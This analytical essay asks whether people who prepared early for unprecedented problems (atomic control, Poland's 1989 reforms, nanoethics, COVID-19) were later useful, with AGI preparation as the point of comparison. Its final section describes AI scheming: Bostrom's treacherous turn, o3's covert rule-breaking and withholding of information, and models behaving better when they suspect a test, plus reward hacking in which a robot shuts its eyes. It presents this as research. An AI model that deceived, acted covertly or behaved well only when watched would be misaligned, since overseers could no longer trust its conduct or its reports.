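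Experience can affect how people behave in unrelated situations without making them wiser. In *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving* (2017), Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and P. Raghavendra Rau studied chief executives who had lived as children in places hit by natural disasters. They report that executives exposed to deadly disasters without extreme consequences ran their companies more aggressively, for example by taking on more debt. Executives who had seen disasters at their worst were more cautious than other executives.

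Executives learn very little from a flood about how much a company should borrow. If these results are right, they carried over a feeling about danger, and how badly the disaster had turned out determined whether it made them bolder or more cautious. A minister who once got through a tense military standoff might approach an AI crisis with the same misplaced confidence. Researchers can detect such attitudes in past leaders fairly easily, but it is much harder to show whether the leaders' decisions were better, because no two leaders face the same crisis.

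### The people who are still in post

Anyone looking for crisis veterans will mostly find people whose last crisis went well, because the others are more likely to have lost their jobs. This makes experience look more useful than it is. Suppose that half of all crisis managers are skilled and have a 70% chance of a good result, while the rest have a 50% chance. If only those with good results keep their jobs, 58% of those who remain will be skilled. Keeping a job through a crisis is therefore weak evidence of skill, and a government that hires from this group will still get a less skilled manager about two times in five.

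In experiments published in 2008 as *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to evaluate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one who failed. People who learned that earlier missions had narrowly escaped disaster also became more willing to take the same sort of risk.

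So organisations may promote people for having been lucky, and those people may then take bigger risks. An official who lost her job after a failed evacuation may know much more than they do about why evacuations fail. She would be worth consulting on plans for digital minds or space conflicts, at least about how organisations break down, but a search for people with successful records would leave her out.

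### Performance that stays behind

Even a skilled person may owe much of her success to her workplace. In their 2008 paper *Can They Take It With Them?*, Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda tested this by following star Wall Street analysts, whom investors had ranked among the best at assessing companies' shares. An analyst who changes employers covers much the same companies and can take all her knowledge with her, so her performance ought to carry over well.

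The star analysts who changed firms did worse immediately and were still doing worse five years later. The decline was greatest among those who moved to weaker firms and those who moved alone. Those who moved between equally good firms also did worse, but only for two years. Those who moved to a better firm, or who brought colleagues with them, had no significant decline.

Analysts chose whether and when to move, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of moving. Some may have left because they expected a bad year. The rankings also came from clients' votes, so part of the decline could have been a loss of visibility. But a general loss of motivation wouldn't easily explain why analysts who brought their teams did so much better.

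Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano avoided some of these problems by studying heart surgeons who did the same procedure at more than one hospital during the same period. In their 2006 paper, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, they compared death rates after surgery, adjusting for how ill the patients had been. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved when he had recently done more operations there. Extra operations at other hospitals made no significant difference, so the benefit of practice mostly did not carry over. Huckman and Pisano suggest that this is because surgeons become familiar with each hospital's staff, equipment and routines.

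For a specialist in post-AGI problems, the nearest equivalent is probably a move from a research institute to a government department once the problem becomes urgent. She might know more about digital minds than anyone else in the department and still need a year to learn whose approval she needs, which lawyers write quickly and which data she can trust, and that may be too long during an intelligence explosion. Governments could reduce the loss by hiring whole teams, or by giving outside specialists regular work in the department beforehand.

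### Knowing people before the disaster

Emergency managers often say that a disaster is the wrong time to exchange business cards. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave some support to this view in its 2004 report, which judged the emergency response at the Pentagon mainly a success and listed strong professional relationships and trust among the responders as one of three reasons. It also thought that the response in New York had been far more difficult for reasons unrelated to such relationships, so comparing the two sites can't show how much the relationships helped.

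In *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009), Donald Moynihan studied several American emergencies in which many agencies worked under one temporary command. Agencies disputed who was in charge despite the formal chain of command, and he found that trust partly made up for the limits of formal authority. In *Collaborative Emergency Management* (2008), Naim Kapucu studied the four hurricanes that hit Florida in 2004. He reported that planning before the season and open communication between emergency managers and elected officials significantly affected how well communities responded.

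Well-run counties probably plan early, communicate openly and also have better equipment and staff, so good relationships could be a cause of a good response or just another sign of a competent government. People who remember a response going well may also remember their colleagues more fondly. And Florida's officials used their contacts for another hurricane, whereas people working on post-AGI problems would need theirs for something new.

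The strongest evidence on the value of a contact comes from lobbying. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left Congress, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24%. The fall was immediate and lasting, and larger if the senator had been powerful. The senator's departure didn't reduce what the lobbyists knew about politics, so the lost 24% was probably the value of knowing the senator.

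The same result shows how suddenly a contact can become less useful. A specialist in space law who has spent ten years getting to know foreign ministers could lose much of that advantage in two or three elections. Even if only a fifth of her contacts leave their positions each year, about two-thirds will have left after five years and about nine-tenths after ten.

Other relationships simply lapse. Ronald Burt's 2002 paper *Bridge Decay* followed bankers in a large organisation, concentrating on relationships that connected otherwise separate groups. Nine in ten of these were gone a year later, meaning that the bankers no longer named each other as people they had worked with substantially. Specialists in post-AGI problems would depend on such relationships, since they need to know engineers, diplomats and lawyers who mostly don't know one another.

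But a relationship can survive years without contact. For *Dormant Ties* (2011), Daniel Levin, Jorge Walter and Keith Murnighan asked executives on a business course to seek advice on a current project from people they had been out of touch with for years. They found that the advice was useful and often novel, and that the trust between former close contacts had lasted. The executives chose whom to call and had time to do it, but the result suggests that an old colleague who has left the foreign ministry may still give valuable advice even if she can no longer get anyone a meeting.

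Contacts and subject knowledge also go out of date for different reasons. A century of technological progress in ten years could make much of a specialist's knowledge wrong, but people would still change jobs at roughly the normal rate, unless the upheaval brought down governments and companies. Contacts could therefore hold up better than knowledge during an intelligence explosion. They would do worse during a long wait for one, because people retire whether or not technology advances.

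### What standing can buy

A specialist's standing matters because decision-makers are more likely to listen to someone they have heard of. Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested this in a 2022 experiment they called *Nobel and Novice*, inviting more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's.

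The paper was the same each time, so the laureate's standing changed how people received the argument without making it any better. Such standing could help a specialist on digital minds who has a week to persuade a government, and it would help just as much if the specialist were wrong. But the reviewers worked in fields where the laureate's prize is respected, and there is no comparable experiment on whether a reputation in space law would impress the head of an AI company.

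### Which assets have the best evidence?

Rehearsal has the strongest experimental support, as long as the exercises vary and the later problem follows the same underlying principles. Experiments also support the claim that people with standing are more likely to be listened to. We can't tell from these experiments how much of either benefit would last ten years or carry over to an unfamiliar subject.

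The evidence that contacts are useful is observational. The lobbying study is fairly convincing because the senators' departures changed the lobbyists' connections but not their knowledge. Research on contacts in disasters can't separate the effects of good relationships from those of good management. Observational studies also suggest that people who move with their colleagues maintain performance that they would lose by moving alone.

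The belief that veterans of one crisis will handle a different kind better is mostly an assumption. Leaders do seem to carry over an appetite for risk or a fear of it, but that could help or hurt. For a government preparing for AGI, the evidence better supports keeping a capable team together and giving it varied exercises than hiring one famous veteran and relying on that person to know what to do.

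## What happened when people prepared for earlier unprecedented problems?

Experiments with pilots are over in a day, while a specialist in post-AGI problems may wait decades to use what she knows. Historical cases cover longer periods, though they weren't designed as experiments. A few people thought about atomic bombs before anyone could build one, Polish economists living under communism planned a market economy, philosophers debated the ethics of nanotechnology that didn't exist, and health officials prepared for pandemics. For each group, we can ask what they learned beforehand, how the real conditions differed, what they used, and whether any success came from their knowledge, judgement, contacts or position.

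### From a novel to a chain reaction

H. G. Wells wrote *The World Set Free* in 1913. In the novel, people harness atomic energy for industry and then build atomic bombs, which destroy the world's major cities in a war set in 1956. The survivors hold a conference and form a world government.

The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in Berlin in 1932 and thought of it only as fiction. In September 1933 he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, had dismissed talk of large-scale atomic power as moonshine. Walking through London soon afterwards, Szilard realised how atomic power might work. If one neutron could split an atom and release two more, each of those could split another atom, and the number of atoms splitting would double at every step. About 80 doublings would split roughly a kilogram of uranium.

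Szilard first suspected that the element to use was beryllium, not uranium, because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium, and he couldn't interest his colleagues in a systematic search. But he applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. By his own later account, he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. When he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms split, he saw the danger immediately, and later that year he pressed the American government to start work on a bomb.

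Physicists in several countries realised within months that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, so Szilard's five years of thinking probably gave him only a small lead in the physics. But he sensed the consequences earlier than most. Dafoe credits Wells with helping Szilard foresee that avoiding an arms race would require some form of global control.

The novel was much less useful as a guide to how such control might come about. Wells's leaders make peace after atomic bombs have ruined cities on all sides. In 1945 only the United States had the bomb. It had just used the bomb in winning a war, and its main rival, the Soviet Union, was working hard to build one.

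### Good forecasts, little influence

Scientists who thought about the bomb before 1945 made some good predictions. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just under five years later. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had expected the Soviet Union to take much longer. Many people believed Groves over the scientists because they assumed he knew the most secrets.

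Groves's secrecy rules also prevented Szilard, Bush and Conant from making their case properly, and even kept information from the armed forces. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met both Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing a crime. Neither leader acted on Bohr's advice, even though his Nobel Prize and his meetings with the two men who could have acted on it gave him about as much standing and access as any specialist could hope for.

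### Seven weeks in 1946

In January 1946 the State Department asked five men to work out how the world could control atomic energy. They were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb; David Lilienthal, who had run a public electricity agency; and three company executives. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

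The five men who drew up the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* began with widely different views and expected at most to list some options. The report's introduction, reproduced by Atomic Archive, describes how they visited the bomb factories, questioned scientists, industrialists and geologists, and agreed on the essentials of the plan after a month. They finished within eight weeks of their first meeting.

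Zaidi and Dafoe say that Oppenheimer had to teach the others, who knew very little about atomic energy. That probably understates the knowledge of one of the executives, the chemist Charles Thomas, who had directed work on polonium for the bomb. Still, the board is a good example of able people learning a new subject fast enough to be useful. That could give some comfort to a government that had to convene a similar group on digital minds, although the board had a working technology to inspect and one of the world's best-informed people to explain it.

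They also couldn't easily tell when Oppenheimer was wrong. He believed that mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel would "denature" it, making it useless for bombs but still good for power stations, so countries could safely run their own. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the kind of denaturing the plan required isn't technically possible. Doubts surfaced within two weeks of the report's release on 28 March 1946. On 9 April, the State Department told the press that Groves had assembled leading scientists from the bomb project to examine how much safety denaturing would provide.

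The board had earlier ideas to work from, even though its members said they had no preconceived plan. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* shows that much of the thinking about atomic control came from the campaign to control aviation. In the 1920s and 1930s, British internationalists proposed that an international body regulate or own the world's aircraft and keep the peace with its own air force. After Hiroshima, internationalists applied similar ideas to atomic energy.

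Lilienthal came to regret part of this approach. In 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, he told an audience at Princeton that he and others had followed a myth in assuming that a weapon so powerful and so new required an equally radical political solution. Zaidi thinks Lilienthal exaggerated how uniform the proposals had been. But if Lilienthal was even partly right, the board's expertise on the bomb encouraged a mistake about politics, where most of its members had no special expertise.

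### Who was in the room

The American government chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who wanted the plan to look like his own, to present it. He added swift punishment for violators, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and wanted the Soviet Union to disclose its resources first. The Soviet Union responded by demanding that the United States destroy its bombs within three months. In December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's version, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

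Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning any of several causes would have been enough to produce it. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Better preparation might not have changed the result, so the failure doesn't prove the preparation was poor. Zaidi and Dafoe advise readers to treat the episode as a single observation and to learn from the steps along the way rather than the outcome.

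Those steps suggest that being close to the decision-makers mattered most. Scientists had great public prestige and shaped the most detailed proposal, but President Truman made the decisions with a small circle that didn't include them. As a result, they couldn't prevent Baruch's appointment or respond effectively to news of Soviet spies in February 1946. After one meeting, Truman described Oppenheimer as a "cry-baby scientist". George Kennan, one of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, thought the scientists' movement was politically naive.

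The 1946 plan for international control may still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that applies that plan's idea to advanced AI, though most of the researchers it reviews take the episode as a warning.

### A hobby in Warsaw

The best case for preparing early comes from Poland. In 1978 the economist Leszek Balcerowicz gathered an informal group of young colleagues to design a better economic system. He said in Euromoney's *CEE architects of transition* that they wanted to be realistic, so they kept their blueprint within the limits set by Poland's place in the Soviet bloc.

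That blueprint was for a kind of market socialism, with more room for markets but without full democracy or an end to Soviet power. It was ready when the Solidarity trade union emerged in 1980. After the government imposed martial law in December 1981, the group gave up hope of persuading it. Balcerowicz recalls in an interview for PBS's *Leszek Balcerowicz* that he turned instead to the economic system that would be best if Poland were free. The group studied privatisation, liberalisation and public finances. He says in an interview with Wellisz (2017) in *Window of Opportunity* that they didn't assume any of this would be useful in their lifetime.

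Less than eight years later, Poland had a non-communist prime minister, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, who needed somebody to run the economy. Balcerowicz became finance minister and deputy prime minister in September 1989, and his programme started on 1 January 1990. Parliament had about three weeks to pass 11 major bills.

If the group had stopped in 1981, little of its blueprint would have survived, because it depended on continued Soviet control, which was about to end. The blueprint was useful in 1989 partly because a political defeat, the imposition of martial law, had made the group's members stop assuming early on that this control would last. The specialist in digital minds would be doing the same exercise if she reworked her subject with one rule changed, except that the Poles were forced into it.

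### What the economists could use

Balcerowicz says his studies had taught him that a country with hyperinflation must quickly stop printing so much money, and that small, gradual reforms of socialist economies had failed. He had also read about Latin America, and Argentina's repeated failures to end inflation convinced him that the first attempt had to succeed, because each further attempt would cause people more hardship.

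Balcerowicz drew on both subjects when he added wage controls to the usual Latin American measures. The owner of a private firm resists wyages rising too fast because he loses money. In a state firm under weak control, nobody has that incentive, so workers can push up wages and inflation continues even when the government cuts its deficit. Balcerowicz calls the controls a Polish contribution that his group had studied long before. Someone who knew only the Latin American cases could easily have copied the usual measures without adding them.

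He also acted on the idea that people would accept radical change for a short time after a breakthrough like that of 1989. He thought a government should use this period of "extraordinary politics" to make many reforms at once. The group had little time to decide, but it already knew roughly what it wanted to do.

Balcerowicz had to learn other things in office. He discovered only after accepting the job that the state had hidden domestic debts. The previous government had kept the balance of payments secret until June 1989, when it emerged that Poland had no foreign currency reserves, even for essential imports such as medicine. He accepted the International Monetary Fund's argument for fixing the exchange rate, and says choosing the level was extremely difficult.

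The programme's forecasts were poor. The government expected industrial output to fall by 5% in 1990, but it fell by about 25%. Unemployment reached 6.3%, compared with a forecast of 2%. Economists have argued ever since about how much of the fall the programme caused. Years of study had given the team a direction and a set of measures, but the team still couldn't predict how a socialist economy would respond.

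### A team and four conditions

Balcerowicz's knowledge would have achieved little without a post in government. He told Foreign Policy News that his was the only group that had worked systematically on reform, and that Mazowiecki noticed him after learning about it. Polish History adds that the economist Stefan Kawalec suggested Balcerowicz to Mazowiecki's adviser Waldemar Kuczyński. Balcerowicz, who was about to leave for a visiting professorship in Britain, first turned the job down.

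He accepted on four conditions. The reform had to be massive, rapid and radical. He would also bring his own team, chair the cabinet's economic committee, and have a say in who got the other economic ministries. He says the team was one important reason he accepted. A former student took charge of winning support in parliament. Asked what he had left undone, he mentions pensions and health care, and says he would have done more if he had had more people to work with.

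This is close to what Dafoe's field-building model would predict, since the group's most valuable product may have been its members. It also fits the evidence that star analysts do better when they move with their colleagues. But it fits poorly with the idea that crisis experience transfers. Balcerowicz had gone from running seminars to running a ministry, and Kuczyński recorded complaints in his diary that Balcerowicz ignored the prime minister.

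This account relies heavily on Balcerowicz's memory, years after the programme had made him famous. He has a motive to see his policies as the direct result of his seminars.

### The plan that lost

In *TINA and alternative strategies for Polish economic transformation* (2020), Jerzy Osiatyński, another of the economic ministers in 1989, rejects the common belief that Poland had no alternative. In January 1989, nine experts from a government council spent five days in Stockholm and wrote a 78-page report on what Poland could learn from Sweden. They admired how Sweden had closed its shipyards while helping the workers into new jobs. In early October, weeks after the new government took office, ministers and senior officials met to discuss the report.

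Nothing came of the report. Osiatyński explains that the cabinet could consider it only as a consistent set of policy instruments, and nobody had developed it beyond a general framework. If that was the decisive difference, it strongly supports preparing early. The side that had a programme ready when the decision came had worked on the problem for a decade, while the other had returned from a short visit with an attractive idea.

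But Osiatyński also describes pressures unrelated to who was better prepared. Poland had stopped servicing its foreign debt in 1981 and needed billions of dollars. Prices were rising by 20–30% a month before the programme began. Creditors and the International Monetary Fund wanted rapid stabilisation, and nearly everyone supported it at the December 1989 meeting of the government's Economic Council, which many foreign experts attended. Some participants doubted that the Swedish example applied. Sweden had found new jobs for about 11,000 shipyard workers, while Poland would soon have hundreds of thousands of unemployed people.

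A less prepared finance minister would therefore probably have adopted a similar reform, perhaps later and with less conviction. The American economist Jeffrey Sachs was also in Warsaw, and Balcerowicz credits him with persuading those who still had doubts. Preparation seems to have affected the speed and details of the reform more than its general direction.

Poland's later success doesn't show how good the programme was, because its cause is disputed. The think tank FOR, which Balcerowicz founded, points out that only Poland and the Czech Republic had exceeded their 1989 output by 1996. Kolodko and Nuti call it naive to credit the success to the shock of the early 1990s, and emphasise the strategy that followed from 1993. Kolodko introduced that strategy as finance minister, so each side is defending its own record.

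### Ethics for machines nobody built

In the early 2000s, governments began spending heavily on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Some writers expected tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, repair ageing bodies or connect brains to computers. Philosophers and social scientists received grants to consider the consequences, and the journal *NanoEthics* began publishing in 2007.

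Its first issue included *If and Then*, in which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked much of this work. He objected that an author would begin by saying that if a certain technology became possible, society would face some grave question, and a few pages later would discuss the question as though the technology were on its way. Nordmann thought this wasted ethical concern, which is scarce, on implausible futures and drew it away from what scientists were already doing.

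Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that ethicists should work on whatever does the most to promote what is morally valuable, even if it isn't the most current or most likely problem. An unlikely problem may deserve attention if enough is at stake. She added that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance about which technologies to pursue, because they have to choose before anyone knows what will work.

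Roache seems right in principle. A 1% chance of helping with a problem 1,000 times as important is worth more than a certainty of helping with an ordinary one. But the calculation needs an estimate of that chance, and Nordmann's complaint was that authors stopped asking whether it was 1% or one in a million. Authors could have satisfied both Roache and Nordmann by continuing to treat the technology as uncertain and saying which conclusions would be useful even if it never came.

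Machines that assemble goods atom by atom have not arrived. Instead, manufacturers put very small particles into sunscreens, coatings, clothing and food, and regulators had to decide whether they were safe. Toxicologists knew much more about this than people who had studied self-replicating machines. In 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat substances in nanoparticle form as new chemicals. The European Union banned titanium dioxide as a food additive in 2022, after its food safety authority could no longer rule out that it damages DNA.

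The people and methods outlasted the scenarios. David Guston, who directed a large American centre on nanotechnology and society, became the founding editor of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* in 2014. Jack Stilgoe, who had worked on public discussions of nanotechnology in Britain, published a general framework for responsible innovation with Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten in 2013 and later led research on self-driving cars. Eric Drexler, whose books had made atom-by-atom manufacturing famous, later wrote about superintelligent AI. These careers show that people could take their skills and standing to new subjects, but it is harder to show that they made better decisions there than newcomers would have.

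### Trolley problems and real cars

Philosophers had long discussed whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Self-driving cars seemed to make the question practical. In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, but would rather not ride in one. Two years later, Edmond Awad and colleagues published *The Moral Machine experiment*, which used almost 40 million decisions about whom a car should spare, made by people in 233 countries and territories.

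Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, died in Arizona in 2018. According to American accident investigators, Uber's test car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and the human supervisor was looking at a phone. The crash was therefore unlike a trolley problem, in which the driver knows exactly who is on each track.

The practical disputes over driverless cars have been about perception, supervision, honesty towards regulators and how to compare machines with people. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her, stopped and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally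 passed stopped school buses. That same month, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stuck at dark traffic lights. When a Waymo car hit a child near a Californian school in January 2026, the company argued that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

Some of the earlier work reached the law. In 2017, a German ethics commission rejected any choice between victims of unavoidable accidents based on features such as age or sex, and Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving includes a similar rule. Bonnefon and his colleagues have also argued that the dilemma still arises in a statistical form. A car that keeps further from cyclists moves closer to oncoming lorries, so its programming distributes risk even if it never faces a choice between two victims. How to distribute that risk is a better question than the original, and people who had studied the original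 may have found it sooner. But most of what researchers learned from the millions of answers about whom people would spare has had no evident use on the road.

### Prepared for influenza

Britain had spent years preparing for a pandemic. Its government's 2017 risk register listed an influenza pandemic that might kill up to 750,000 people in the country, and a new infectious disease other than influenza that might kill up to 100. COVID-19 was of the second kind and killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

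The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The country's main strategy dated from 2011 and was designed for influenza. Officials had assumed they couldn't stop such a virus from spreading, so they had concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. Ministers more or less abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived. The Inquiry also criticised advisers for groupthink and said they had not been free enough to disagree.

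Influenza and COVID-19 differ in ways that affect planning, even though they seem similar enough that planning for one should count as near transfer to the other. Both are respiratory diseases that fill hospitals, but COVID-19 takes longer to develop after infection, which gives health workers more time to trace and isolate contacts. There were also no proven drugs against it. Britain had spent more than £400 million stockpiling the influenza drug Tamiflu, which was of no use against COVID-19.

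British officials had a chance to notice the problem in 2016, when they held an exercise about MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. The exercise led to recommendations on contact tracing and quarantine, but the government didn't build the capacity to do either on a large scale. Like the experiments on rehearsed emergencies, the episode is evidence for varying the scenario, but it also shows that a varied exercise is of little use if nobody acts on the results.

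Preparation that didn't specify a disease worked better. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, British researchers wrote and approved a protocol for studying patients with any severe new infection, and they activated it in January 2020. In March, Peter Horby and Martin Landray's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient nine days after they drafted its protocol. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The researchers hadn't known which drug would work, but they knew from earlier epidemics that trials usually start too late.

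### After SARS and MERS

Taiwan and South Korea had each faced a dangerous coronavirus in the years before COVID-19. After SARS in 2003, Taiwan set up a permanent command centre for epidemics. Taiwan's vice-president in 2020, the epidemiologist Chen Chien-jen, had been health minister during the SARS outbreak. On 31 December 2019, Taiwanese officials began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan.

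MERS infected 186 people in South Korea in 2015 and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency and investigators could trace infected people's movements. Regulators approved the first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. By the end of that year Taiwan had recorded seven deaths, South Korea about 900 and Britain more than 70,000.

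Experience helped in these two places, through laws and agencies that officials built after the earlier outbreak, but it doesn't fully explain the difference. New Zealand, which had almost no experience of SARS, also kept deaths very low by closing its borders and imposing a strict lockdown. Canada had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia, with 44 deaths, yet its recorded death rate from COVID-19 in 2020 was roughly 20 times South Korea's. China had built a national reporting system after SARS, but local officials in Wuhan still suppressed early warnings.

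Earlier experience can work well in one phase of a crisis and fail in the next, as it did in Hong Kong during the COVID-19 pandemic. People there remembered SARS and adopted masks early, and only about 200 had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2021. But many elderly residents were still unvaccinated when the much more infectious Omicron variant arrived, and more than 9,000 people died within a few months. Remembering SARS would not have taught anyone the need to vaccinate elderly people, because there had never been a SARS vaccine.

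### The work behind the vaccines

The design of the COVID-19 vaccines is the strongest case for detailed subject knowledge. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process. A vaccine works better if it teaches the immune system to recognise the spike before the change, but the protein tends to collapse into its later shape. In 2017, Barney Graham, Jason McLellan, Andrew Ward and colleagues published a way to prevent this in the MERS spike by replacing two of the protein's building blocks with proline, which is stiff.

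Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new virus in January 2020. Researchers could make the same change at the corresponding place in its spike, and Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax also used the change in their vaccines.

Oxford and AstraZeneca's vaccine prevented most severe disease without the two prolines, so adding them wasn't indispensable. CureVac's vaccine included them but was only 48% effective in its main trial, partly because it faced newer variants. The successful mRNA vaccines also depended on years of research into chemically modified RNA and the fatty particles that carry it into cells.

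Unlike specialists in digital minds, Graham and his colleagues got prompt feedback from the laboratory at each step, first on another respiratory virus and then on MERS. The new spike protein was also similar enough to the old one that most of their knowledge still applied.

Even some work that seemed wasted later proved useful. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi had developed a vaccine against SARS but couldn't find the money to test it in people once the disease had disappeared. They adapted the method to COVID-19, and India authorised the resulting vaccine in December 2021.

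### Did readiness scores predict anything?

In October 2019 three organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. Both then had many more Covid-19 deaths than countries ranked well below them. Enoch Abbey and colleagues reported in 2020 that the index didn't predict how well rich countries had responded to the pandemic.

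That early analysis had to rely on reported figures, which are hard to compare between countries. Countries with good health systems tend to count more of their deaths and have more old people, who are much more likely to die of COVID-19. Both differences would make well-prepared countries look worse than they were.

Researchers tried to deal with this in two later analyses and came to different conclusions. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* adjusted for factors such as age and still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths among the infected. People's trust in their government and in one another was associated with fewer infections. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths not recorded as COVID-19, and adjusted for each country's age structure. They found that countries with higher scores had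 done better on average, though the United States remained a clear exception. Some of the team had worked on the index. Countries with high scores also tend to be rich, so the association may not be causal.

The index measured whether a country had laboratories, plans and trained staff, but it was much less able to measure whether leaders would use them or the public would cooperate. If the later analysis is right, these assets help on average, but the American case shows that bad decisions can outweigh them.

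### Preparations nobody remembers

| Case | What people could still use | What no longer fitted | What seems to have mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control | The chain reaction, early warnings of an arms race | Denaturing, hopes for one worldwide solution | Position |
| Poland | Studies of inflation and failed reforms | Market socialism, forecasts of output | A team with a programme, then position |
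| Nanotechnology | Methods for discussing new technologies | Scenarios about atom-by-atom manufacturing | People who moved to other subjects |
| Self-driving cars | A rule against ranking victims | Choices between known victims | Engineering and regulation |
| COVID-19 | Spike design, dormant trial plans, laws made after SARS and MERS | Britain's influenza strategy | Subject knowledge for vaccines, institutions for containment |

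These cases are a poor sample of all the times people have prepared for something new. Historians write about Szilard because atomic bombs were built, and journalists interviewed Balcerowicz because he became a minister. If communism had lasted another 30 years, his group's papers would probably be little known. Even the group's market socialism blueprint is remembered mainly because the same people later succeeded with something else.

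Suppose that 50 small groups each spend years on a different problem, and each problem has a 4% chance of arriving while its group is still active. If the chances are independent, about two groups will be needed on average, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will be. Those that are needed will look farsighted. The other 48 or so will leave few records, so a reader who knows only the famous examples will greatly overestimate the value of starting early.

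Nanoethics is a useful case partly because it escaped this filter. Academics publish their work whether or not anybody needs it, so the papers on machines that never arrived are still in libraries. COVID-19 also led to public inquiries, which deliberately look for failed preparation. For a fairer estimate, a researcher could find out what became of every group that a foundation or ministry paid in, say, 1980 to study distant problems.

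## Did ideas about AI from before language models apply to them?

Early papers on AI safety, like those on nanoethics, can still be read whether or not events bore them out. They raised concerns about machines that nobody could build yet, and companies have since built some that are at least similar. Most of these are based on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Three bodies of work from 2014 to 2016 are worth comparing with these machines. All three are famous, so they aren't a fair sample of what people wrote at the time, but they can't have been written to fit ChatGPT, which came out in 2022.

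### A machine with a final goal

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine far cleverer than people might have no goal except making paperclips. He also argued that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to seek many of the same things along the way, such as resources, continued existence and protection against changes to their goals. If so, good behaviour in tests might prove little. A machine whose goals conflicted with ours would do best to cooperate while it was weak and stop cooperating once people could no longer control it, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

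He didn't tie these arguments to one design, and he also considered superintelligence based on copies of human brains. But he mostly assumed an agent that plans how to achieve a lasting final goal. Language models have fit that assumption only in part. Learning to predict text doesn't give a program any obvious final goal, and the first chatbots mostly answered questions. Companies have since trained language models to work on long tasks with little supervision, which makes them more like the agents he described.

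Researchers who test these models have already run into the weakness he pointed out. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But statements that the situation looked like a test were common in the models' written reasoning, and the researchers found evidence that this belief reduced covert actions. They couldn't rule out that it explained some of the improvement.

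Bostrom was right that good results can mislead, but the experiment doesn't show that the models had the motive he had in mind, which was to behave well until they had a chance to do otherwise. Training may simply have taught them to be careful in situations that look like tests.

### The robot that shuts its eyes

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deliberately stayed away from superintelligence. They thought that extreme scenarios encouraged imprecise speculation, and they wanted problems that researchers could study with the systems they had. Most of their examples involve an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

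- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** people can't inspect its work often enough to teach it everything they care about.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
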